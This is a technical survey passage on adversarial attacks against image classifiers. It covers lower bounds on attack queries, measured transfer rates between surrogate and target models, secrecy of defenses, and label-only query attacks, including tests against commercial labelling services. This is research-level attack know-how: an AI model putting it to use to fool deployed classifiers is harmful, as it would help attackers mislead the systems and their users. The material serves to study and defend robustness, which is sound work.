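Głuch and Urbanke describe the result in terms of entropy. In their account, a learning algorithm is safer if its decision boundary varies unpredictably from one training set to the next. This variation helps only if it also changes which attacks work. In the threshold example, the learned threshold can take infinitely many values, but one perturbation works against all of them.

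### A measure of transfer between retrained models

The quantity s measures transfer as the share of retrained models on which the best single perturbation succeeds. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm can look for this perturbation by drawing fresh data, training surrogates and testing which perturbation works on the most of them. The target is one more model of the same kind, so the theorem guarantees a high query count only when perturbations almost never transfer between retrained models.

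If one perturbation works on 10% of retrained models, the bound is log₂(0.99/0.1), or about 3.3 queries. The bound reaches 50 queries only if no perturbation works on more than about one retrained model in 10¹⁵.

An attack may need many queries even when the lower bound is low. Suppose 10% of models share a weakness and each of the others has its own. The attacker still has to succeed on nearly all of the other 90%, and applying the counting argument to those models alone can give a much higher bound.

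For ordinary image networks, s is probably large. The ten ResNet-18 networks in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* differed only in their random seed. The researchers used between one and seven of them to search for a single perturbation in pixel space that would make 20 images of one class look like another class. The perturbations' success rate on the remaining networks was about the same as on the networks used to make them, or slightly lower. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports a similar pattern for malware. Examples crafted on a model with a different seed still fooled the target, and with more retrained surrogates the attack became almost as effective as a direct attack on the target.

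Neither experiment measures s. The image networks shared their training data, and success rates on individual inputs do not show how often an attack reaches half of the maximum damage. But if a perturbation did reach that level on 99% of retrained models, the query complexity would be zero.

### Nearest neighbors on two intervals

Głuch and Urbanke apply the theorem to a classifier that gives each input the label of the closest training example. The natural inputs lie on two parallel intervals in the plane, one for each class, a distance z apart. Each interval has length m and contains about m training examples at random positions, so neighboring examples are about 1 apart on average. The attacker can move an input by z/10.

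The classifier makes mistakes where an interval has a long gap between training examples. For example, if z = 3 and the attacker shifts an input on the upper interval straight down by 0.3, the input ends up 2.7 above the lower interval. The classifier then mislabels it if the lower interval has an example almost directly below and the upper interval has none within about 2.7 on either side. Knowing the gaps in one stretch of an interval doesn't help predict the gaps elsewhere, so an attacker who wants to find all the weak spots has to search the whole length.

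The proof compares perturbations chosen in advance with attacks that use knowledge of the gaps. A perturbation chosen in advance moves each input to one particular place, which is in the error set only if a long gap happens to be there. An attacker who knows the gaps can also move inputs sideways toward them. For large m, the attack chosen in advance falls short of the informed one by a fixed percentage, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in m. By the counting argument, an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to m to close this difference.

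This result covers only near-optimal attacks, which must do at least a share 1 − λ of the maximum damage, and the paper does not give a value for λ. With z = 3 and a large m, shifting every input straight toward the other interval fools the classifier on about 0.4% of inputs, while an attacker with full knowledge could fool it on at most about 0.57%. The shift therefore does about 70% of the maximum damage with no queries, and the query complexity under the main definition is zero.

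The proof also needs the intervals to be far apart. With the paper's constants, the proof's key inequality first holds when z is about 30. At that distance, fewer than one input in 10²² is vulnerable, so the guarantee is nontrivial only for training sets of roughly 10²² examples or more. A sharper proof might cover smaller distances.

An attacker who wants just one mistake has a much easier task. With z = 3, they can submit shifted inputs until the classifier mislabels one, which takes about 250 tries on average, however large the training set is.

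If the learner separates the same intervals with a straight line, the attacker has far less to find out. Głuch and Urbanke argue, without a formal proof, that the attacker can locate two points on the line by binary search. Finding each point to within a thousandth of z takes about ten queries, so around 20 are enough for any m.

If the learner picks the maximum-margin line, which runs midway between the intervals when m is large, shifting a point by z/10 cannot move it across the line. The adversarial risk and the query complexity are then both zero. A low query complexity can therefore mean either that a classifier is easy to attack or that no attack on it can succeed.

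Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that nearest-neighbor classifiers behave similarly in higher dimensions. In d dimensions, such classifiers can need on the order of 2^(d log d) training examples, so a bound proportional to the number of examples would be enormous, but so would the training set.

### Errors on two concentric spheres

The second example comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). Each natural input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere the point is on. Gilmer and colleagues used 500 dimensions. One of their classifiers was a quadratic network. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid.

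In suitably rotated coordinates, the ellipsoid's equation is Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1. The network classifies every input correctly if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1. After the network was trained on a million examples, 325 coefficients lay outside this range, but its estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. A typical input's length is spread over all 500 directions, so the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small largely cancel out.

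Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors on a sphere must be close to most inputs. For any classifier that errs on 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 2.33/√d. In 500 dimensions this is 0.10, compared with a gap of 0.3 between the spheres.

Głuch and Urbanke analyze a simplified model of the network's errors. The error set is a single cap, the part of one sphere beyond a flat cut, and contains 1% of that sphere. The cap's direction is random and secret. The attacker can move a point by at most the distance from the sphere's center to the cut, again about 2.33/√d. An attacker who knows this direction can move the half of the sphere nearer the cap into it.

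Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. A direct calculation shows that a perturbation can move about 12% of the points on the sphere into either of two perpendicular caps, but not into both at once. A perturbation that is nearly optimal for one direction therefore fails to be nearly optimal for almost all others. A perturbation's success probability s is exponentially small in d, so a near-optimal attack needs a number of queries at least proportional to d.

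This result also does not apply to attacks that do only half of the maximum damage. A perturbation that splits the contested 12% evenly does about 87% of the maximum damage against both caps, so comparing two directions at a time cannot rule out weaker attacks.

Głuch and Urbanke also describe an attack that reaches half of the maximum damage with a number of queries proportional to d. The attacker queries random points on both spheres and averages the ones that the classifier gets wrong. These points all lie in the cap, and their average points roughly toward its center because their differences in other directions mostly cancel out. The attacker then moves every input in that direction. In 500 dimensions, about 20,000 queries should yield around 100 mistakes, enough for the attack.

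The step from one cap to a real network relies on conjectures.

| Error set | Lower bound on queries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One cap | Order d | Proved for near-optimal attacks |
| k caps in independent random directions | Order d | Depends on the cap conjecture |
| k caps in a given arrangement, rotated at random | Order d/k | Depends on the cap conjecture |
| A trained quadratic network with 1% risk | Order d | Conjectured |

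The bounds for several caps come from turning an attack on many caps into an attack on one. If the caps are independent, the attacker can invent the other k − 1 caps and simulate answers about them without querying the target. If the caps have a given arrangement, each simulated query can require k real queries, which gives a bound of d/k. These conversions produce a weak attack on the single cap, and the cap conjecture states that even such an attack needs order d queries. For k = 1, the conjecture covers attacks that do half of the maximum damage. The paper describes its theorem for one cap as equivalent to this case, but the theorem covers only near-optimal attacks.

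An ellipsoid takes about d² numbers to describe, so Głuch and Urbanke expect that an attacker can succeed against the real network with on the order of d² queries. They have not constructed such an attack.

They also state that a classifier with a fixed risk can tolerate perturbations about √d times larger when the attacker's queries are limited than when they are unlimited. This relies on an earlier bound of theirs that is too strict. With half the budget above, or about 1.16/√d, an unlimited attacker can move only about 12% of the sphere into a 1% cap, however large d is, whereas the earlier bound implies that this share keeps growing with d. A classifier with 1% risk can therefore withstand perturbations of order 1/√d reasonably well even without a query limit, so adding a limit cannot increase the tolerable size by a factor of √d.

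### A secret random partition

A defender can add unpredictability on purpose. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, do this to an existing classifier by dividing the input space into random cells, each narrower than the distance Δ between the two classes. Their defense gives each input the label that the original classifier gives to most natural inputs in the same cell.

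The new classifier's risk is at most twice the original's. Each cell contains natural inputs from only one class, so the new classifier is wrong on a cell only if the original was wrong on at least half of it. To change the answer, the attacker has to push an input into another cell without knowing where the cells end. Two given points a distance ε apart fall in different cells with probability at most a constant times √d × ε/Δ.

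If the defender redraws the cells after every query, the attacker succeeds with probability at most twice the original risk plus a term of order √d × ε/Δ. If the defender redraws them only every k queries, the second term is k times larger. With d = 500 and Δ = 0.3, as for the spheres, and ignoring constants, the second term is about 7% for a single query at a budget of ε = 0.001. It exceeds 100% for budgets above 0.013, so the bound gives no guarantee at the budget of 0.10 used for the caps.

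The corresponding guarantee against an attacker who knows the cells has d in place of √d. Keeping the cells secret therefore allows perturbations about √d times larger for the same guarantee. The defense is impractical for images because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the dimension.

In the later paper, Głuch and Urbanke restate this result as a lower bound of order Δ/(√d × ε) on the query complexity. The restatement cannot hold in general, because their definition measures success relative to the adversarial risk. Suppose the new classifier errs on 1% of natural inputs, and ε is so small that the adversarial risk is 1.5%. An attacker who leaves every input unchanged achieves more than half of that risk without any queries, yet the restated bound grows without limit as ε shrinks. The original guarantee does not have this problem, because it limits the attacker's absolute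 success rate.

Random answers alone have proved a poor defense in experiments. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) is a hard-label attack for classifiers that may answer the same query differently each time. When tested against it, several leading randomized defenses offered almost no extra robustness. This result does not contradict the theorem, because a partition that stays fixed between redraws hides information in a different way.

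### A bound that grows with accuracy

The last theorem covers attacks that do half of the maximum damage, and it applies to any learning algorithm that meets three conditions.

- With probability at least 99%, the learned classifier has a risk of at most δ.
- With probability at least 99%, its adversarial risk is at least η.
- For every point within ε of a natural input, the probability that the learned classifier mislabels it is at most C × δ.

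The query complexity is then at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)).

The proof again starts with a perturbation chosen in advance. It moves each input to a fixed point, which a randomly trained classifier mislabels with probability at most Cδ, so its average damage over training sets is also at most about Cδ. The perturbation succeeds only if it does damage of at least η/2, and by Markov's inequality this happens for at most a share of about 2Cδ/η of training sets. Using this share as s in the main theorem gives the bound, where the factor of 3 covers the small failure probabilities.

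With a risk of 10⁻²⁰, an adversarial risk of 1/2 and C = 1, the bound is log₂(1.67 × 10¹⁹), or about 64 queries. The risk of 10⁻²⁰ is the estimate for the quadratic network with 325 wrong coefficients. Głuch and Urbanke also give that network an adversarial risk of 1/2 at a budget of about 0.18, but Gilmer and colleagues report that distance for a different network, built from ReLU units. C = 1 is also an assumption. The symmetry of the spheres makes it plausible that no point on them is especially likely to be mislabelled, but nobody has proved the same for the nearby points an attacker can reach.

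Halving the risk adds only one query to the bound. For a classifier with 1% risk and 90% adversarial risk, the theorem guarantees that an attacker needs at least just five queries when C = 1. To guarantee at least 1,000 queries at an adversarial risk of 1/2, the risk would have to be below 10⁻³⁰¹.

The third condition essentially rules out transfer. If 10% of retrained models mislabel even one point within the attacker's reach, Cδ is at least 0.1 and the theorem's lower bound on the number of queries is at most two. The proof needs the condition only on average over natural inputs, so a few such points would have little effect. The proof fails if most natural inputs have a point within ε that many retrained models mislabel.

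## Transfer rates measured between real models

Experiments on image classifiers show that separately trained models often share mistakes, but the success rate of transfer attacks ranges from below 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the attack, the budget, the target and how success is counted.

### From one ResNet-50 to other networks

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark from February 2026, compares more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions. In most of its tests, the surrogate is a ResNet-50 and the attacker changes each pixel value in 1,000 photographs by at most 16/255. An attack succeeds on a photograph if the target mislabels the altered version. The table shows results for five attacks, averaged separately over three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers.

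| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Other convolutional networks | Transformers | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 49% | 45% | 16% | 40% |
| I-FGSM (ten small steps) | 99.6% | 29% | 12% | 40% |
| MI-FGSM (ten steps with momentum) | 99.9% | 50% | 23% | 41% |
| MEF | 99% | 94% | 82% | 48% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Taking ten small steps instead of one makes the attack almost perfect against the ResNet-50 surrogate but worse against every other undefended network, because the extra steps fit the perturbation to the surrogate's peculiarities. The newer attacks are designed to avoid this. MEF searches for a perturbation whose neighbors also produce a high loss, and OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly shifted copies of the image. However, several later attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, which was already available as a baseline.

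All five attacks transferred less well to transformers than to convolutional networks, but the gap nearly vanished when the surrogate was a transformer. LL2S, an attack designed for transformers, fooled the four convolutional networks on 84% of photographs and the three other transformers on 86%. For TGR, another such attack, both figures were 69%. So how much a difference in architecture reduces transfer depends on which architecture the surrogate has.

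It is much harder to make a target give a particular wrong label than any wrong label. DeCoWA, which warps the image slightly before computing each gradient, made VGG-16 mislabel 98.7% of the photographs but give the attacker's chosen label on only 20.7%. L2T, the strongest targeted attack from the ResNet-50, succeeded 80.5% of the time on VGG-16 and 41.5% on the transformer ViT.

The benchmark also tested ensembles that used all four convolutional networks as surrogates. The near-perfect rates on those networks are therefore white-box results, and only the rates on the other targets measure transfer. The basic ensemble method averaged 54% on transformers, compared with 23% for MI-FGSM with the ResNet-50 as the only surrogate.

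The same review describes attacks on language models, some of which also transfer from one model to another.

### Defended targets

In the last column of the table, even the weakest attacks have a 40% success rate against an adversarially trained network, probably because the network mislabels almost that many photographs without any attack. The benchmark doesn't report its error on unaltered photographs, but the success rate barely changes from FGSM to MI-FGSM, although these attacks differ greatly in strength against other networks. The targeted attacks also support this explanation. All but one succeeded on at most 0.3% of photographs against this network, which rarely gives the attacker's chosen label by accident. The exception is OPS at 45.2%, which is odd because its targeted rate against the undefended VGG-16 was only 19.7%.

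Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, avoided this problem by counting an attack as successful only if it changed the target's answer. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 4/255. LGV, which attacks a series of further-trained versions of the surrogate, succeeded on 90.1% of photographs against an ordinary ResNet-50 and on 2.9% against an adversarially trained one. No other pure transfer attack did better against the adversarially trained network, but the white-box attack AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8%. Against Swin-L, one of the most robust public classifiers, the transfer attacks succeeded on 0.2% to 1.1% of photographs and AutoAttack on 26%.

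All of those transfer attacks used ordinary surrogates. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) also tested defended surrogates in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, using nine attacks and 181 models. The table gives the targets' average error rates, including mistakes they make without an attack. The defended surrogate is the one ranked in the middle for robustness.

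| Surrogate | Target | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Ordinary | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 77.4% | 57.4% |
| Defended | Ordinary | 26.8% | 32.4% |
| No attack | Defended | 12.3% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary | Defended | 14.8% | 30.0% |
| Defended | Defended | 21.3% | 32.6% |

On CIFAR-10, attacks from an ordinary surrogate added 2.5 percentage points to the error of defended targets. Attacks from a defended surrogate added 9.0, and the best of them added 17.2. This fits the earlier finding that robust models are sensitive to the same parts of an image. Among ten defended surrogates, however, robustness against white-box attacks did not reliably predict how well their attacks transferred.

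The evidence conflicts on whether robust surrogates work better than ordinary ones against ordinary targets. Djilani and colleagues' results match the table. Ordinary surrogates beat robust ones by 35 points on average against an ordinary ResNet-50, though that average includes two attacks that also query the target. But Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found the opposite on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255. MI-FGSM fooled four ordinary targets on 76.0% of 1,000 photographs when the surrogate was robust and on 44.0% when it was ordinary. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ordinary surrogate was again far better, at 83.9% against 29.1% and 24.9% for two robust ones. The larger budget may explain the ImageNet result, but the models also differed between the studies.

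Jiang and Chen also show that randomly resizing the image before each gradient computation, as many attacks do, can help an ordinary surrogate but hurt a robust one. On ImageNet, resizing raised the ordinary surrogate's average transfer rate from 44.0% to 58.6% and lowered the robust surrogate's from 76.0% to 65.7%. An evaluator who leaves resizing on with a robust surrogate will therefore overestimate the target's robustness.

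### Whether a defender should keep the defense secret

Since attackers do better when their surrogate matches the target, a defender might gain by hiding whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues used their measured error rates to calculate how much. These are the rates for the attack VNI-FGSM on ImageNet:

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.2% | 30.0% |
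| Defended surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

A defender whose choice is public should use the defended model. The attacker then picks a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.4%. A defender who can keep the choice secret should randomly pick the ordinary model 21.5% of the time. The attacker can then no longer be sure of matching the model, and the error rate falls to 36.1% with either surrogate. Announcing the 21.5% would not raise the error rate, because it doesn't reveal which model is in use.

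Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the benefit was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. These effects are very small. In the VNI-FGSM example, replacing the middle defended surrogate with the most robust one changes the error rate on defended targets by 0.36 points, slightly more than the benefit of secrecy.

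The attacker gains much more from having a defended surrogate available at all. This option raised the error rate by 12.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points on ImageNet, compared with using only ordinary surrogates. An attacker can try it without the defender disclosing anything, and many published evaluations of transfer attacks leave it out.

### Which examples count

A single experiment can yield several different transfer rates. Suppose a target mislabels 240 of 1,000 photographs before the attack and another 100 after it.

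- Over all 1,000 photographs, the rate is 34%.
- Over the 760 that the target first got right, it is 13%.
- Suppose the altered versions of 400 of those 760 fool the surrogate, and 90 of the 100 new mistakes are among them. Over examples that fool the surrogate, the rate is then 22.5%.

The last way of counting measures how well a successful attack carries over, while the others also reflect how often the attack works on the surrogate. The distinction matters a great deal for one-step attacks but rarely for modern ones, which fool an ordinary surrogate almost every time. In the February 2026 benchmark, FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 49.2% of photographs and VGG-16 on 54.6%. Depending on how much these two groups overlap, between 8% and 100% of the examples that fooled the surrogate also fooled VGG-16. For I-FGSM, which fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of photographs, the range is 36.2%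 to 36.6%.

The choice of which photographs to count also affects comparisons between attacks. For the robust surrogate and a ConvNeXt target, Jiang and Chen found that random resizing lowered the transfer rate by 16.2 points over all photographs and by 19.0 points over those the target had classified correctly.

Differences in how studies count errors explain only part of their disagreement. In the July 2026 comparison of four classifiers, OPS at a budget of 4/255 fooled ordinary targets on 14.3% of the photographs that every model had classified correctly. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, OPS at the same budget raised the error of ordinary ImageNet classifiers from 24.2% to 68.0%. If all the new mistakes were on photographs the targets had first classified correctly, OPS fooled them on about 58% of those photographs. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of models or from how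 the researchers ran the attack.

Some details of a test can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be in practice. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* points out that several studies test images with fractional pixel values, whereas a real attacker usually has to submit an ordinary image file. Researchers also tend to give each attack the same number of steps, even though some attacks take far longer per step than others. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) recommends giving each attack the same running time instead. In its experiments, this let some attacks take more steps and reach notably higher success rates.

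### Shared training data and shared classes

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks and found that some papers compare a new attack with older ones that had less information. In one such case, they gave the older attack equal access, and the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

The attacker's knowledge of the target's training data is easy to overlook because researchers often take both surrogate and target from the same public collection of ImageNet models, which share the same training images and 1,000 classes. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 published methods, nearly all of which their designers tested this way.

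To measure how much this helps, they collected about two million new photographs from Flickr and Google and trained surrogates on small subsets of the classes. They then trained a generator to produce perturbations that fooled the surrogates, and tested them on three standard ImageNet networks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy these networks lost on average.

| Surrogates | New photographs, 14 classes | New photographs, about 25 classes | Same data and 1,000 classes as the target |
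|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Attacks built on surrogates trained on about 25 classes of new photographs lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 points less than those built on surrogates that shared everything with the target. Standard tests therefore exaggerate the threat from an attacker without the training data, but most of the accuracy loss remains. The attacker doesn't need the full class list either. Ten of the 25 classes were not among the target's labels, and attacks using three surrogates that each recognized only a single class still lowered the targets' accuracy by 33.6 points.

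The experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the classes, because both changed together. The surrogates that shared everything were also trained on far more photographs. Jalwana and colleagues tested only six classes and do not state the size of the perturbation, so their results can't be compared with those of the other studies. Their new photographs may also closely resemble ImageNet's, since both come from the web. Someone attacking a medical or industrial system might have much less suitable data.

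### Classifiers built on hand-designed features

Before deep learning, many image classifiers relied on hand-designed features such as the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which divides an image into small cells and records the directions of the edges in each. Such a coarse summary might filter out adversarial perturbations. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) by altering CIFAR-10 images to fool a VGG-16 network and passing the altered images' HOG features to simpler classifiers.

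With one set of HOG parameters and a budget of 4/255, FGSM cut the accuracy of a kernel support vector machine from 74% to 31%. It cut the accuracy of AlexNet, an early deep network, from 90% to about 77%. Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features provide no inherent defense.

The evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest, because the HOG classifiers were tested on their own training images. The kernel machine classified only 33% of new, unaltered images correctly. Its 31% accuracy under attack could mean only that it no longer recognized images it had memorized, and a harmless change might have had the same effect. The study includes no comparison with random noise.

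A linear support vector machine gives cleaner evidence. It was right on 42.0% of its training images and 41.3% of new ones, so it had memorized very little. FGSM still cut its accuracy to 27.4%, so the perturbations probably transfer to HOG features, although this classifier was inaccurate even without them.

FGSM did more damage than PGD to every HOG classifier and to AlexNet. In the February 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM, a close relative of PGD, also transferred less well than FGSM to every undefended network. The likely cause, whatever kind of features the target uses, is that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate. Hsain and colleagues treat the HOG result as a reversal of the usual order, in which PGD is the stronger attack, but that order holds for white-box attacks rather than transferred ones.

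### Estimating the risk for one target

A company can't test its classifier against every surrogate an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing a few surrogates, some similar to the target and some dissimilar, and estimating the overall risk by regression. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two networks agree on which inputs they represent as alike. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 with one another, so they suggest using at least one surrogate that scores above about 0.55 with the target and at least one that scores below about 0.35.

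They report no experiments. Measurements by Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the result against a defended target can depend heavily on whether the surrogate is also defended. The proposal might miss this if it relies only on CKA.

Cox and Bunzel require at least three surrogates and suggest that five or more would be better. Even with five, if all the attacks failed, the company could be 95% confident only that fewer than 45% of the surrogates attackers might use would succeed. This assumes that the company and the attackers draw surrogates at random from the same population. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 surrogates. Deliberately varied surrogates may reveal weaknesses sooner, but they do not support this statistical guarantee.

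### Theory and experiment compared

The theorems and the experiments often concern different attackers.

| Family of results | Inputs allowed | Targets | What the attacker knows | Must inputs look natural? | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth generator | Within ε of a natural input | Two classifiers that mostly agree | Both classifiers | No | For most inputs, one perturbation changes both answers, possibly along with the true label |
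| Shift between class averages | Within ε | Linear models, and networks that preserve the direction | The class averages | No | The shift fools the model on some inputs |
| Directions shared by linear classifiers | Any distance in one direction | Linear classifiers that fit the training data | The training data | No | The direction eventually fools all of them |
| Errors off the data manifold | Within ε | Models that fail at the same distance from the data | The surrogate | No | What fools the surrogate fools the target |
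| Gradient bounds | Within ε | One smooth model | The surrogate | No | Upper and lower limits on the transfer probability |
| Ensemble bounds | Within ε | An average over the models the surrogates come from | Several surrogates | No | Nearly the best average loss, with enough surrogates |
| Adversarial game | Within ε | Every classifier in a class | The class | No | A minimum average loss on each classifier |
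| Transferable Attack | Any | Every defender of bounded size | Samples from the task | Yes, to every such defender | Every defender errs, on certain tasks |
| Queries to a fixed classifier | Any, at a cost | One classifier from a known family | Answers to queries | No | How many queries find a nearly cheapest evasion |
| Queries with secret training data | Within ε | Models from a known learning algorithm | The algorithm, the data distribution and answers to queries | No | A minimum number of queries |
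| Experiments on images | Usually within 4/255 to 16/255 | Up to 85 public classifiers per dataset | Surrogates, usually with the target's training data | No, but the budget is small | Nothing beyond the models tested |

The ensemble test in the February 2026 benchmark supports the prediction from the geometric theorems that different classifiers share adversarial examples. The attack had full access to four convolutional networks and fooled each of them on at least 99.4% of photographs. Adding up the failures shows that a single altered version fooled all four networks for at least 98.8% of the photographs. With the same basic method but only the ResNet-50 as surrogate, the attacker fooled the other three networks on 37% to 58% of photographs, so an attacker with one model often fails to find the shared perturbations. The test doesn't confirm the smooth-generator explanation, because the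 networks may share these weaknesses for other reasons.

The data also fit the prediction that using more surrogates helps, at least for attacks on transformers. The results for defended models agree with the first-order estimate, in which the damage depends on both the length of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's gradient. On CIFAR-10, attacks from a defended surrogate added 20.9 points to the error of ordinary targets, while attacks from an ordinary surrogate added 2.5 points to the error of defended targets. Ordinary models tend to have larger gradients, which probably explains the difference.

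The theory of the adversarial game predicts that an attacker can guarantee little against any class that contains a robust and reasonably accurate classifier. The rates of around 1% against Swin-L, compared with 90% against an ordinary ResNet-50, show how far an average can be from the worst case. These rates don't give the value of the game, since a better attack might succeed more often.

The manifold theorem assumes that the surrogate and the target fail at the same distance from natural images, so that every successful attack transfers. That assumption does not hold for the ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, because I-FGSM fooled the first on 99.6% of photographs and the second on only 17.7%. A weaker version of the assumption may still hold. DRA, one of the strongest attacks in the benchmark, first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of natural images. It fooled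 the adversarially trained network on 70.8% of photographs, more than any other attack.

Smoother surrogates produce better attacks only in some settings. Adversarial training usually makes a model smoother, but adversarially trained surrogates did worse against ordinary targets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at 4/255. They did better only on ImageNet at 16/255. Much of the original evidence for theories of transfer comes from easier conditions. Djilani and colleagues list ten explanations of transfer and the experiments behind them, and five of those experiments included no defended targets.

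In the MNIST counterexample, standard attacks on one model failed completely on the other. No pair of networks in these experiments behaves quite like that, though attacks from ordinary models on the most robust ones come close to failing completely.

These benchmarks don't test the central claims about Transferable Attacks. They include defenses that clean or randomize an image, but they record only whether the final label is wrong, not whether a defender could have flagged the input. They also don't limit the defender's computation relative to the attacker's, and no finite set of public models can represent every possible defender.

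These experiments don't test the query bound for secret training data either. To test it, researchers would have to retrain a network many times on fresh data, then compare the damage the same perturbation does to each copy with the damage from a white-box attack on that copy.

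## Query counts measured in practice and what a surrogate model saves

If an image crafted on a surrogate fails to fool the target, an attacker who can query the target can keep adjusting it. An attacker without a surrogate can search from scratch. In both cases, the number of queries depends heavily on what the target returns.

### Scores and labels

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, implemented 29 query attacks. Some see the target's scores, and others see only its label.

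An attacker who sees the classifier's scores usually starts at the original image. Suppose a step of length 0.1 in some direction lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.80 to 0.78. The logarithm of the probability falls by 0.025, so its slope in that direction is about −0.25. Once the attacker knows the score of the current image, measuring the slope in each new direction takes one more query, and nearly every query provides some information.

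A label stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary, so an attacker usually learns nothing from a small step away from the original image. Most label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the target already misclassifies, often a badly distorted one, and move it toward the original. To compare two directions, the attacker can measure the distance to the boundary along each. Binary search finds a distance to within a thousandth of the range in about 10 queries, so the comparison takes about 20 queries instead of three.

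Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, ran the same attack using either the classifier's scores or its labels, with about 490 queries for each of 100 ImageNet photographs. The average perturbation under the max norm was smaller with scores than with labels, by 20% against a ResNet-50 and 13% against a vision transformer.

### Success rates at different budgets

The table gives results for two recent label-only attacks that use no surrogate. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests DPAttack, which tries to cause any wrong label. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that must produce a chosen wrong label and starts with one image of the chosen class. The perturbation limits use the max norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

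| Target | Limit | Wrong label | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | Any | 92% | 97.5% | 100% |
| CLIP model, ObjectNet | 0.05 | Any | 67.5% | 78.5% | 92.5% (6,000 queries) |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Chosen | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Chosen | 1.9% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | Chosen | 2.3% | 5.3% | 30.4% |
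| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.2 | Chosen | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

As with transfer attacks, forcing a chosen label is much harder, even when the limit on ImageNet is four times as large. Having more images of the chosen class helps. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet at 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% with one such image to 77.4% with 30.

The number of queries also varies greatly between images. Against the ResNet-50, DPAttack's successful attacks took 180 queries on average, but the median was 39. Zheng and colleagues found that some images were hard for every query attack they tested, and that these images tended to lie far from the decision boundary.

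Recent progress has been greatest at small query budgets. With 50 queries, DPAttack fooled the ResNet-50 on 55% of images, compared with 22.5% for ADBA, the strongest earlier attack in the test. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack reached 97.5% and ADBA 93.5%. Much of the early advantage comes from a better starting direction. DPAttack's main starting pattern imitates the mix of coarse and fine detail in the image and reached the decision boundary at an average distance of 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA, which starts by brightening every pixel equally.

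Liu and colleagues also tested four commercial image-labelling services. With a limit of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, and its successful attacks averaged about 20 queries. These rates may overstate the danger, because a photograph often has several reasonable labels and a change in the top one isn't necessarily a serious mistake.

Average query counts can be misleading because they usually leave out failures. In the ResNet-50 test with up to 5,000 queries, two older attacks, HopSkipJump and RayS, averaged 210 and 522 queries. But HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of images, while RayS succeeded on all of them. If each failure counts as 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's average rises to about 4,000.

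### What the guarantees cover

Liu and colleagues prove several theorems about particular ways of searching. They do not bound the number of queries for every possible attacker.

One theorem is about guessing at random whether to raise or lower each of d pixel values. It says how many guesses m are enough for at least one of them to have a cosine of ζ or more with the target's gradient, with probability 1 − δ:

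m ≥ ln(1/δ) × exp(C × d × ζ²)

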